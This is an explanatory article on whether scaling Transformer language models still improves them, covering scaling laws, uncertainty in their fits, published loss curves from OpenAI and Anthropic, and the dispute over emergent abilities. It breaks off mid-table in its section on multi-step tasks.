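# Does scaling Transformer language models still yield large capability gains? The evidence from mathematics and software security

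## What is being scaled, and what do scaling laws predict?

Scaling a large language model means training a larger neural network on more text with more computation. It became the main way to improve models after 2020, when researchers at OpenAI showed that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as size, data and computation grow together. Since about 2024, critics have argued that further scaling yields little improvement and that any continuing progress comes from other sources. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about what "scaling works" means, since the phrase can mean several things and the published formulas directly support only one of them.

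### How developers build a language model

A language model handles text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary of common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To produce a sentence, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again.

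Nearly all large language models use the Transformer, a neural network design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A Transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part determines which earlier tokens are relevant to each token and mixes information from them into that token's list. The feed-forward part then transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the network converts the last token's list into probabilities for the next token. The adjustable numbers that control these operations are called parameters, and a model's size, N, is the number of parameters it has.

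Training begins with pretraining, in which developers run the network over a very large body of text and code. At each position, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions. Later stages make it more reliable. In one of them, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers, and training strengthens the behavior that led to success.

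Computation also matters after training. A finished model can write out thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts at one problem, and the computation this takes is called inference compute. An agent is a model in a loop with tools. It runs code, reads the result and selects the next step, alone or in a team of copies. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes pretraining as supplying knowledge, later training as making it accessible, and the surrounding software as letting the model apply it. The classic scaling laws cover only pretraining.

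### Measuring the error

Pretraining loss is the average error of a base model's next-token predictions on text it was not trained on. For example, if each word in "Water boils at 100 degrees" is one token, the model assigns a probability to "boils" given "Water", then to "at" given "Water boils", and so on. The error at each step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 1 gives an error of zero, and the error grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The table uses invented probabilities for two models.

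| Correct next token | Smaller model: probability | Error | Larger model: probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boils | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.03 | 3.51 |
| at | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| degrees | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| **Average (the loss)** | | **1.44** | | **1.16** |

The loss is measured in nats and is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. For the smaller model it is 4.2, so the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens at each step.

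Most of the remaining error in the table comes from the word "boils". A sentence that opens with "Water" could continue with "is", "levels", "damage" or hundreds of other words, and no amount of training lets a model predict with certainty which one the writer chose. Because text is partly unpredictable, even a perfect model would have some loss, called the irreducible loss.

The other quantity in a scaling law is training compute, C, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. A standard approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the factor of 6. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per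 parameter, for a total of about six.

### Kaplan's law and Chinchilla's

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, and plotted the loss against model size, data and compute. The points fell on straight lines on logarithmic axes, which indicates a power law. This means that multiplying size, data or compute by a fixed factor multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95, provided that data was plentiful. Ten times the compute, allocated optimally, multiplied it by about 0.89. The shape of the network had little effect. A wide six-layer model came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model of similar size, so the number of parameters can serve as the measure of size.

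Their paper also recommended spending a growing compute budget mostly on bigger models. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. The large models of the next two years fit that pattern. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that this was the wrong split. From over 400 training runs at DeepMind they estimated that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They tested the estimate by training a model named Chinchilla with Gopher's compute budget, a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its tokens. Chinchilla was better on nearly everything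 they measured. They also proposed the formula that most later work builds on:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the penalty for using a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. The exponents α and β set how quickly these penalties shrink as N and D grow. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

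Hoffmann and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning-rate schedule, the plan by which the adjustments to the parameters get smaller during training. Kaplan's team used one schedule for runs of all lengths, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) instead attributes the disagreement to two other choices: Kaplan's team left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary, and they mostly used very small models, in which those parameters are a large share of the total. Simulating runs from the Chinchilla formula with those same two choices yields an exponent close to Kaplan's. The two studies disagreed about how to divide compute between model size and training data, but both found that loss falls smoothly with scale, and neither explanation challenges that finding.

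### What ten times the compute buys

Chinchilla, for example, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10²³ operations. With these values, the loss formula gives 0.083 for the parameter term and 0.163 for the data term. Their sum, about 0.25, is the reducible loss, which more scale could remove. The remaining 1.69 is the formula's floor.

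If compute increases tenfold and the increase is split evenly, parameters and tokens each grow by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The model then has 221 billion parameters and is trained on 4.4 trillion tokens.

| | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter term | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| Reducible loss | 0.247 | 0.175 |
| Irreducible loss (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
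| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.86 |

The total has fallen by less than 4%. In the sentence example, the typical probability of the correct token has risen from 14.4% to 15.5%. This is a small gain per token for a tenfold increase in cost, but it compounds over a text, so the larger model gives a passage of a hundred tokens about 1,300 times the probability that the smaller one does.

Reducing the loss by another 0.072 requires about 35 times as much compute again under the formula, compared with ten times for the first reduction. A third equal reduction would require roughly 3,500 times more on top of that, and a fourth is impossible because less than 0.072 of reducible loss would remain. Diminishing returns have therefore been part of scaling laws from the beginning, and observing them does not show that the law has failed. A loss clearly above the forecast for the compute used would count against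 it.

Each tenfold increase removes about 29% of the remaining reducible loss, and this proportion barely changes from one step to the next. Whether the proportional or the absolute reduction matters more depends on how loss relates to ability, which the formula does not describe.

### How far to trust the constants

The constants in the example need some caution, beginning with an error in the original fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and could not reproduce the reported numbers. The fitting program had stopped too early, because it averaged errors where it should have summed them, and the printed exponents were rounded enough to distort predictions. The faulty fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, at odds with the 20 that DeepMind had actually used. The corrected fit gives

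L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and an optimum of around 20 tokens per parameter, in agreement with the other two methods in the DeepMind paper. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, then found that the paper's parameter counts were themselves ambiguous, by up to 15.2%, and that this made no meaningful difference to the fit or to the ratio. So the practical advice has held up well.

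The estimate of the loss floor, E, has not held up as well. Under the corrected constants, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.157 instead of 0.247, and ten times the compute lowers it to 0.104. The two estimates of E differ by 0.12, which is more than a tenfold increase in compute would reduce the loss under either fit. Researchers infer E by extrapolating a fitted curve, and small changes in the fit move it considerably. The uncertainty in how much further a given model's loss can fall is therefore comparable to the remaining reduction.

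Leaving the floor out is worse, though. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, a 2026 paper on fitting scaling laws with limited budgets, compares fits with and without a floor on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It reports that a pure power law, which has no floor, predicted a loss for the largest model that was 0.50 nats too low when fitted to the five smallest. Anyone who extends a straight line from small models will expect too much of large ones, and may then mistake the normal flattening of the curve for a sign that scaling has stopped working.

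There is also no single set of constants for all language models. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models on 23 versions of a web corpus, which differed in how the text was filtered, deduplicated or rewritten. Every part of the formula changed, including the exponents and the floor, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters varied by orders of magnitude. Loss also depends on the test text and how the tokenizer splits it, so a model with a loss of 1.7 in one paper may not be better than a model with a loss of 1.9 in another.

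Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, recently tested how well these laws forecast. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team fitted a law to small runs and registered a forecast for a much larger one before training it. The larger model had 25 billion parameters and used about 300 times the compute of the runs behind the forecast, and its final loss was within 0.2% of the prediction. This is strong evidence because the team could not adjust the forecast afterwards. But it covers only one carefully controlled training recipe, and the textbook Chinchilla law alone would have been less accurate. When *Meta Models* (2026) fitted that law to the smaller Delphi runs, its loss predictions for seven larger runs were off by 0.149 nats on average, compared with 0.018 for the Delphi team's own forecast.

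Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) are more skeptical in *Ambiguous Fits*. They took four published sets of training runs, applied the usual fitting method, and then searched for other curves that matched the data at least as well. When extended to 300 times the largest run, those curves gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Poor optimization in the standard method explains some of the spread, but not all of it. In a synthetic example, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed 75-fold.

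These findings can be reconciled because the curve is nearly flat at large scale, so a small error in loss corresponds to a large error in compute. For the larger of the two models in the worked example, an error of 0.02 nats is equivalent to a factor of about two in compute. A scaling law can therefore predict the loss of the next training run well but give a poor estimate of the compute needed to reach a much lower loss. Developers mostly need predictions about the next run, but arguments about where scaling will end use the longer-range estimates, which should have much wider error bars than they usually get.

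The fitting method matters even when planning only the next training run. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, estimate that a bias in the most widely used method would waste 6.5% of a training budget the size of that for Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024. That is about $1.4 million, which is small compared with the differences at issue in the plateau debate. They add that developers of small and medium models often deliberately train on far more text than the formula's optimum, because a smaller model is cheaper to run once it is in use.

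### Are frontier models still Transformers?

The laws above describe Transformers, and almost all the early evidence comes from "dense" ones, in which every parameter acts on every token. The open-weight models of 2026, whose parameters anyone can download, differ from that design in a few well-documented ways.

Most large Transformer language models now use a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many feed-forward parts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The total number of parameters can therefore grow much faster than the computation per token, and N in C ≈ 6ND must count only the parameters active for a given token. Google's Switch Transformer had reached 1.7 trillion parameters this way in 2021.

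Attention has changed as well. In the original design, the model compares each token with all earlier ones, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore this in their estimates because they worked with passages of 1,024 tokens, but developers of agents that read whole code repositories have to account for it. Some models store a compressed record of earlier tokens, and others restrict attention to a selected subset; DeepSeek's recent models do both. Hybrid models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, replace most attention layers with recurrent ones, which carry a fixed-size summary forward through the text. Hybrids fit the term "Transformer" only loosely, but they keep attention in some layers and still learn by predicting the next token.

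Even so, the scaling laws remain useful. According to Ardalani and colleagues' summary of earlier studies, changes in architecture mainly shift the coefficients and have little effect on the exponents. A better design lowers the curve without making it much steeper, which is equivalent to multiplying the available compute by a fixed factor. This gain comes from better methods, not from scale, even though a finished product combines both.

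Little is publicly known about the closed frontier models. In 2023 OpenAI described GPT-4 as a Transformer-style model but withheld its size, data and training compute, and such secrecy has since become normal. When OpenAI published a chart of its base models' losses in November 2026, Raschka welcomed it as rare transparency but noted that the horizontal axis shows dates, and asked for the same plot against training compute. The closed models are most likely modified Transformers too, but this is an inference from the fact that competitors whose designs anyone can inspect are only some months behind in results.

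### Three meanings of "scaling works"

The first claim is that loss keeps falling as compute grows. It is the only one the formulas express, and researchers can test it by comparing a new model's loss with a forecast. The best public tests reach about 10²³ operations, far below the largest training runs, so evidence about those runs has to come from the leading labs' own curves. The claim also depends on having enough chips and fresh text, which the formulas don't predict.

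The second claim, that lower loss brings greater ability, does not follow from the first, because loss is an average over every token in a body of text, and most of those tokens have little to do with proving a theorem or finding a bug. Still, comparing Chinchilla with Gopher gives direct evidence for a link. The two models used the same compute, and Chinchilla predicted text better on every part of a standard collection. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four.

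In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) studied the link more systematically with 255 small Transformers. They predicted loss on MMLU questions from compute, and then accuracy from loss. The relationship between loss and accuracy followed an S-shaped curve that also fitted models from other developers. Scale explained only 28% of the variation in loss when the model picked a letter, which is the usual format, but 61% when the full text of each answer was scored. Some of the apparent irregularity in how abilities respond to scale therefore comes from the format of the tests.

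The third claim is that ability arrives in qualitative jumps, with models going from almost never succeeding at a kind of task to succeeding often. This could happen without any jump in the loss if accuracy follows an S-shaped curve. As loss falls steadily, accuracy stays near the bottom, then climbs quickly, then levels off near the top. While accuracy is still flat, forecasters have no trend to extrapolate. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) shows this problem with Marin's Delphi models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The largest model scored 25.9%, 13 percentage points above the prediction of a standard law fitted to the small runs. The researchers then gave the models partial hints, so that even weak ones solved some problems. The hints exposed gains across the small models that the ordinary scores had not shown, and a law fitted to the same small runs came within 3 points.

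One of the three claims can hold while another fails. Loss could keep falling as predicted while nothing that people care about improves. Ability could also rise sharply because of reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, without any progress in pretraining, and an observer who saw only the finished model could easily attribute the gain to scale.

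## Has pretraining loss kept falling at the leading labs?

Leading AI labs rarely publish their models' pretraining loss, so for years outsiders argued about whether pretraining was still improving without seeing the numbers. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with a chart for Claude in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan was also the first author of the 2020 scaling-law study.

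Loss falls over time in both charts, and the lowest points are from unreleased models. But OpenAI's loss hardly moved between 2023 and late 2025, then dropped steeply in 2026. Both charts plot loss against date rather than training compute.

### OpenAI's figures

Pachocki's case for publishing starts from compression. A program can store text in few bits if it gives short codes to the tokens it predicts are likely, and a token with probability *p* then takes about −log₂ *p* bits. This is the loss in different units, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI only make use of an intelligence that comes from training such a compressor on a very large amount of data. On this view, loss is a natural measure of progress, and Pachocki proposes that developers use it when they agree on safety limits.

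Cotra and Denain explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it had held out of training. Private code has an advantage as a test because public text tends to end up in training data, and a model that has memorized a passage predicts it too well.

The table combines values from two summaries. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the figures for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the model in the last row. The others come from Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), which reports Kaplan's discussion of OpenAI's data. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability that the model gave the correct next token.

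| Model | Loss of its base model | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37.2% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | 40.5% |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 40.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 41.6% |
| A 2026 model that produced major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 46.8% |

These losses are hard to compare with Chinchilla's much higher 1.94 because the test text and tokenizers differ. Within the table, loss falls from 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.76 for the newest model, which therefore assigns a 100-token passage about three million times the probability that GPT-4 does.

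OpenAI trained the reasoning models o1 and o3 with RL to write out long chains of thought before answering. Their losses are almost identical to GPT-4o's because the measurement covers only the base model. Such close values also suggest that all three use the same base model or closely related ones. If so, some points in OpenAI's data are new products built on an old pretraining run, and the data cover fewer independent pretraining runs than models.

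### Almost three years with little change

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds little difference between the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models.

OpenAI's statements from the time fit this conclusion. When it released o3 in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) said it was retracing the scaling path in RL. It said it had increased both training compute and the amount of reasoning by another order of magnitude and still saw clear gains. Capability also kept rising in this period. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score, began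 to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024.

The critics who said in 2024 and 2025 that pretraining had stalled were describing a real pattern, at least at OpenAI. The losses of GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, seen alone, would have been good reason to call it a plateau. Raschka takes the chart as confirmation that pretraining was never plateauing and had only become boring while RL and agents got the attention, but that reading gives too little weight to the middle of the curve.

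GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025, had a loss of 0.876, clearly below the 0.90 of the models around it. OpenAI could therefore build a larger base model that predicted code better during the flat stretch, but its next models returned to roughly GPT-4's level. The flat line partly reflects which base models OpenAI chose to build on, and that choice may have depended on the cost of running them as much as on their quality.

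### The drop in 2026

Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analyzed the change two days after OpenAI published its data. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss falls by about 0.022 a year before that point and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

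The ratio varies so much because the early slope is close to zero, and dividing by a small number magnifies any uncertainty in it. At 0.022 a year, loss would fall by about 0.07 between 2022 and early 2026, but it fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. Nearly all of the early decline therefore comes from including the first model in the series. A fit that started with GPT-4 would have an almost flat first line and a much higher ratio, even with the same results in 2026.

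Loss fell from roughly 0.90 for the models of late 2025 to about 0.76 for the model with the mathematics results. That drop of 0.14 within a year is almost twice the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Only a handful of models come after the breakpoint, which is too few to tell yet whether this was a one-time drop or a lasting acceleration.

METR left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit, although Mowshowitz notes a further gap between that model and GPT-6.2. Leaving it out is sensible because a released model's date on the chart is its release date, which can be months after training ended, while an internal model has had no such delay. Mixing the two kinds of date would make the most recent progress look faster than it was.

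### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's data runs from the first Claude model, released in 2023, to systems used only inside the company. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the data ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model has a sharply lower loss.

METR has since added a comparison of the two labs to its analysis. Techkoll reports that METR finds Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's. The contrast is weaker partly because Anthropic's loss kept declining before 2026. The steepest part of Anthropic's curve also depends on the dates of internal models.

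As at OpenAI, loss at Anthropic stayed nearly flat for several months during its earlier decline, while capability kept rising. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, have nearly the same loss, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI still rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

The two curves are on different scales because each lab tests on its own code and may use a different tokenizer. If one lab's tokenizer fits 10% more text into each token, its loss per token, and every change in that loss, will be roughly 10% larger for the same predictions. A steeper curve therefore does not prove faster progress, but each lab's rate of improvement can be compared with its own earlier rate.

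### Did OpenAI speed up or catch up?

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI's drop was sudden because the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved its problems all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model known as "Spud" as two years of research coming to fruition together. The model dates from around March 2026, which is close to METR's breakpoint.

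According to gw, OpenAI first applied the methods it had accumulated over those two years. gw says it also had more computing capacity than its pretraining runs had been using (a compute overhang), so it could now train several progressively larger models in quick succession. The timing is plausible, since gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud and GPT-6.2, and outsiders usually estimate that a very large training run takes three to four months. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat" and faults METR for leaving it out.

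The evidence for gw's explanation is circumstantial. gw infers the dates partly from labels on OpenAI's chart, relies on an industry newsletter for the failed runs, and does not claim to be certain. The losses support part of the explanation. GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so in the first part of 2026 OpenAI's base models were returning to a level the company had reached about a year before. But this recovery accounts for only about a fifth of the fall from 0.90 to 0.76. The rest took OpenAI below its previous lowest loss, and gw's explanation for that part depends on the backlog of research and unused computing capacity.

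Anthropic provides a rough comparison. If the 2026 drop came mainly from OpenAI's recovery, loss at a lab without the same setback should fall more steadily, with a weaker break, and Anthropic's curve looks like that. Capability scores show a similar pattern. In a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the same forum, nostalgebraist observes that each lab's ECI trend sped up only once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company's history therefore matters a good deal, and a sharp bend at one lab is poor evidence about the whole field. Still, Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, which a recovery at OpenAI cannot explain.

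If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future than either of METR's slopes. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or roughly 0.06 a year. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news. To get from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of that range, OpenAI would need about five months at METR's recent rate or about 14 months at the long-run average.

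Pachocki expects progress to be faster than the old average. He thinks a similar burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries, as Lorica reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). That would speed up progress for a different reason than the backlog gw describes. The published losses provide no evidence for or against his prediction.

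### How the measurement could mislead

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz, who relays the concern, doubts it but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. An artefact could arise in several ways, and they do not all distort the curve in the same direction.

The flat stretch of the chart may understate how much GPT-4o improved on GPT-4. Mowshowitz raises the possibility that OpenAI did not correct for GPT-4o's switch to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a passage into 100 tokens and GPT-4 has an average loss of 0.91 nats per token, for a total of 91. The new tokenizer might split the same passage into 95 tokens. A model with exactly GPT-4's ability would still have a total loss of 91 nats, but its average would rise to 0.96, making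 it look worse.

The same switch cannot explain the 2026 drop, which came almost two years later. OpenAI would have had to change tokenizers again, this time to one that splits code into smaller pieces. Dividing the total error by the number of bytes in the text would remove the tokenizer's effect, because the byte count is the same for every model.

The test set is small, but every model predicts the same code, so an unusually difficult file raises all of their losses together. This makes the differences between models more reliable than any single model's loss. The narrowness of the test set is a greater weakness than its size, because a codebase has its own libraries, naming habits and repeated patterns. If OpenAI drew the test code recently, GPT-4 had to predict code using tools that did not exist when its training data ended, while the training data of a model from 2026 included public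 examples of them. Newer models would then have lower losses partly because their data is more recent. Copied or lightly edited versions of held-out files could also have leaked into later training data. There is no direct evidence that either of these happened, but outsiders cannot rule them out because the code is private.

Developers could also have changed the mixture of training data. Raschka mentions the share of code as one of the unglamorous choices that still bring gains. Coding has become a main use of these models, so developers have good reason to include more code, which would lower the loss on code faster than the loss on other text. That would be an improvement, but a narrower one than better prediction of text in general.

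Research on open-weight models suggests that code is a reasonable stand-in for other text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose base models had the same loss and found that their ECI scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. This rate hardly changed whether Ivanov calculated the loss on code, web text or a mixture of training data. Ivanov is unsure whether the finding applies to closed frontier models, and the finding does not rule out a recent shift toward code at OpenAI.

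Some critics object that labs can manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and that would therefore have a very high loss on ordinary text. oaoage lists a similar concern among Anthropic's objections, that training design and test format can shift the number. These are serious problems for a safety limit, because a lab under a limit would want its loss to look high. They matter less for the history of the curve, because making loss look high would hide progress, and the open question about 2026 is whether the drop is overstated.

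Broad capability scores are only a partial check on the loss data, and they do not match it well. Techkoll reports that a METR research note of December 5 finds no break in early 2026 in either the ECI or METR's own capability index. If the drop in loss marked a large gain in general ability, one might expect these indices to show it. The METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how effectively they use many output tokens, as in long reasoning, and that OpenAI's models have varied over time in how much they rely on this skill rather than on a strong base model. This hypothesis, from a lightly reviewed note, would explain why capability rose while loss was flat and why it did not visibly rise faster when loss began to fall.

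Anthropic's curve is the better evidence that OpenAI's drop is not just an artefact. Anthropic used different code and also found loss falling through 2026, apparently faster than before. A flaw in OpenAI's test set could exaggerate OpenAI's drop, but it would not affect Anthropic's numbers.

### From dates to compute

Even a perfectly measured curve of loss against time would not show how much scale contributed. Between models, a lab may use more compute, better data, a more efficient architecture and a better training procedure, all of which lower the loss. Neither lab has published the plot of loss against training compute that Raschka asked for.

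The unknown floor adds to the difficulty, because ten times the compute removes about 29% of only the reducible loss, the part above the floor, under the Chinchilla rule. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the problems with using loss as a limit. The table applies the rule to the fall in OpenAI's loss from 0.90 to 0.76 under three invented floors. The results are rough because the rule comes from older models and different text.

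| Assumed floor | Reducible loss before | Reducible loss after | Share removed | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 23% | about 6 times |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 35% | about 18 times |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 47% | about 70 times |

The same drop in loss is compatible with a sixfold or a seventyfold increase in compute. A company with spare capacity could plausibly manage a sixfold increase within a year, but if the drop corresponds to a seventyfold increase, most of the gain would have to come from better methods and data instead. According to Faisal, Anthropic has indicated that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with under 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had assumed. This suggests that better methods account for a large part of the decline in loss at Anthropic.

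GPT-4.5 is the closest thing in OpenAI's data to a test of scale, because Mowshowitz attributes its lower loss to its size. Under the same three floors, its loss advantage over GPT-4o is what the Chinchilla rule would predict from only 1.4 to 1.9 times the compute. If OpenAI used much more than that, the run fell short of the rule's prediction, which would support gw's claim that pretraining at OpenAI was going badly. But without the compute figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether the run was disappointing or the increase in scale was modest.

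The curves are still strong evidence against the claim that pretraining had reached its limit by 2025. Loss at OpenAI has since fallen by about 15%, and Anthropic's newest internal model has the lowest loss in its series. These results don't establish whether more compute still lowers loss at the rate the formulas predict. Testing that requires a forecast for a stated amount of compute, like the one Marin registered before its largest run. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish comparisons of forecast and actual loss from their own records.

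## Does lower loss bring new abilities, and do they arrive suddenly?

Lower loss at OpenAI and Anthropic matters outside those companies only if models that predict text better can also do more. Researchers have argued about this link since 2022, mostly over whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow or improve gradually in ways that common tests miss. Both views are partly right, because a model's reliability at each small step tends to rise smoothly, while the model can go from almost never completing a long task of many steps to usually completing it. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which loss.

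### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In their results, scores stay close to random guessing over several orders of magnitude of training compute and then rise well above that level. GPT-3 models, for example, scored near zero on a test of simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations. For LaMDA, a Google model family, the same jump came at about 10²³. Some techniques also helped only models trained with enough compute. Asking LaMDA to write out intermediate steps before answering improved its results only above about 10²³ operations.

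The most instructive case is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance at any size. GPT-3's developers suspected the network's design or its training objective, and suggested building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations, then beat chance without those changes, which showed that GPT-3's developers had mistaken a lack of scale for a design flaw.

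Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness came from the scoring. Most reported cases of sudden improvement used all-or-nothing scores, such as exact match, which gives credit only when the whole answer is right. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 60% of the time, it gets the whole answer right only 8% of the time. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the same models' scores improved smoothly with size.

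Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. On six of their emergent tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell even among small models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought scoring was only part of the explanation, because sharp gains also occurred on classification tasks, where a model only has to pick one of a few options, not get a long answer entirely right.

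*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) examines several model families on multiple-choice benchmarks, question by question, and offers an explanation for why their accuracy is hard to forecast. A model earns the point only if it gives the correct option a higher probability than each of the wrong ones. For example, a small model might give the correct option a probability of 10% and a plausible wrong one 15%, while a larger model gives them 20% and 25%. The larger model is better at recognizing plausible answers, but it still scores zero on the question. To forecast accuracy, researchers must therefore also forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers, which fluctuate more than the probability of the correct one.

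The debate continues in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field that discusses whether such abilities really exist. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 mostly support the view that abilities improve gradually, even when scores jump. Held's team found S-shaped curves linking loss to accuracy, and tests with partial hints revealed that Marin's small models had made progress that their ordinary scores didn't show.

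This weakens the claim that abilities appear without warning, but it does not make them easy to predict. Wei and colleagues point out that a forecaster who knows loss improves before the score still cannot tell at what scale the score will start to rise. The forecaster also needs to have picked the task already, and needs a finer measure of progress on it.

### How steady improvement produces a jump

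Some tasks succeed only if every step does, such as a long proof in which every inference has to be valid. If a task has 500 such steps, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*⁵⁰⁰. Raising the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9% therefore raises the chance of completing the task from 0.7% to 61%.

The table compares results on the long task and a short, ten-step task as the model's error rate per step repeatedly halves.

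| Errors per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 0.004% |
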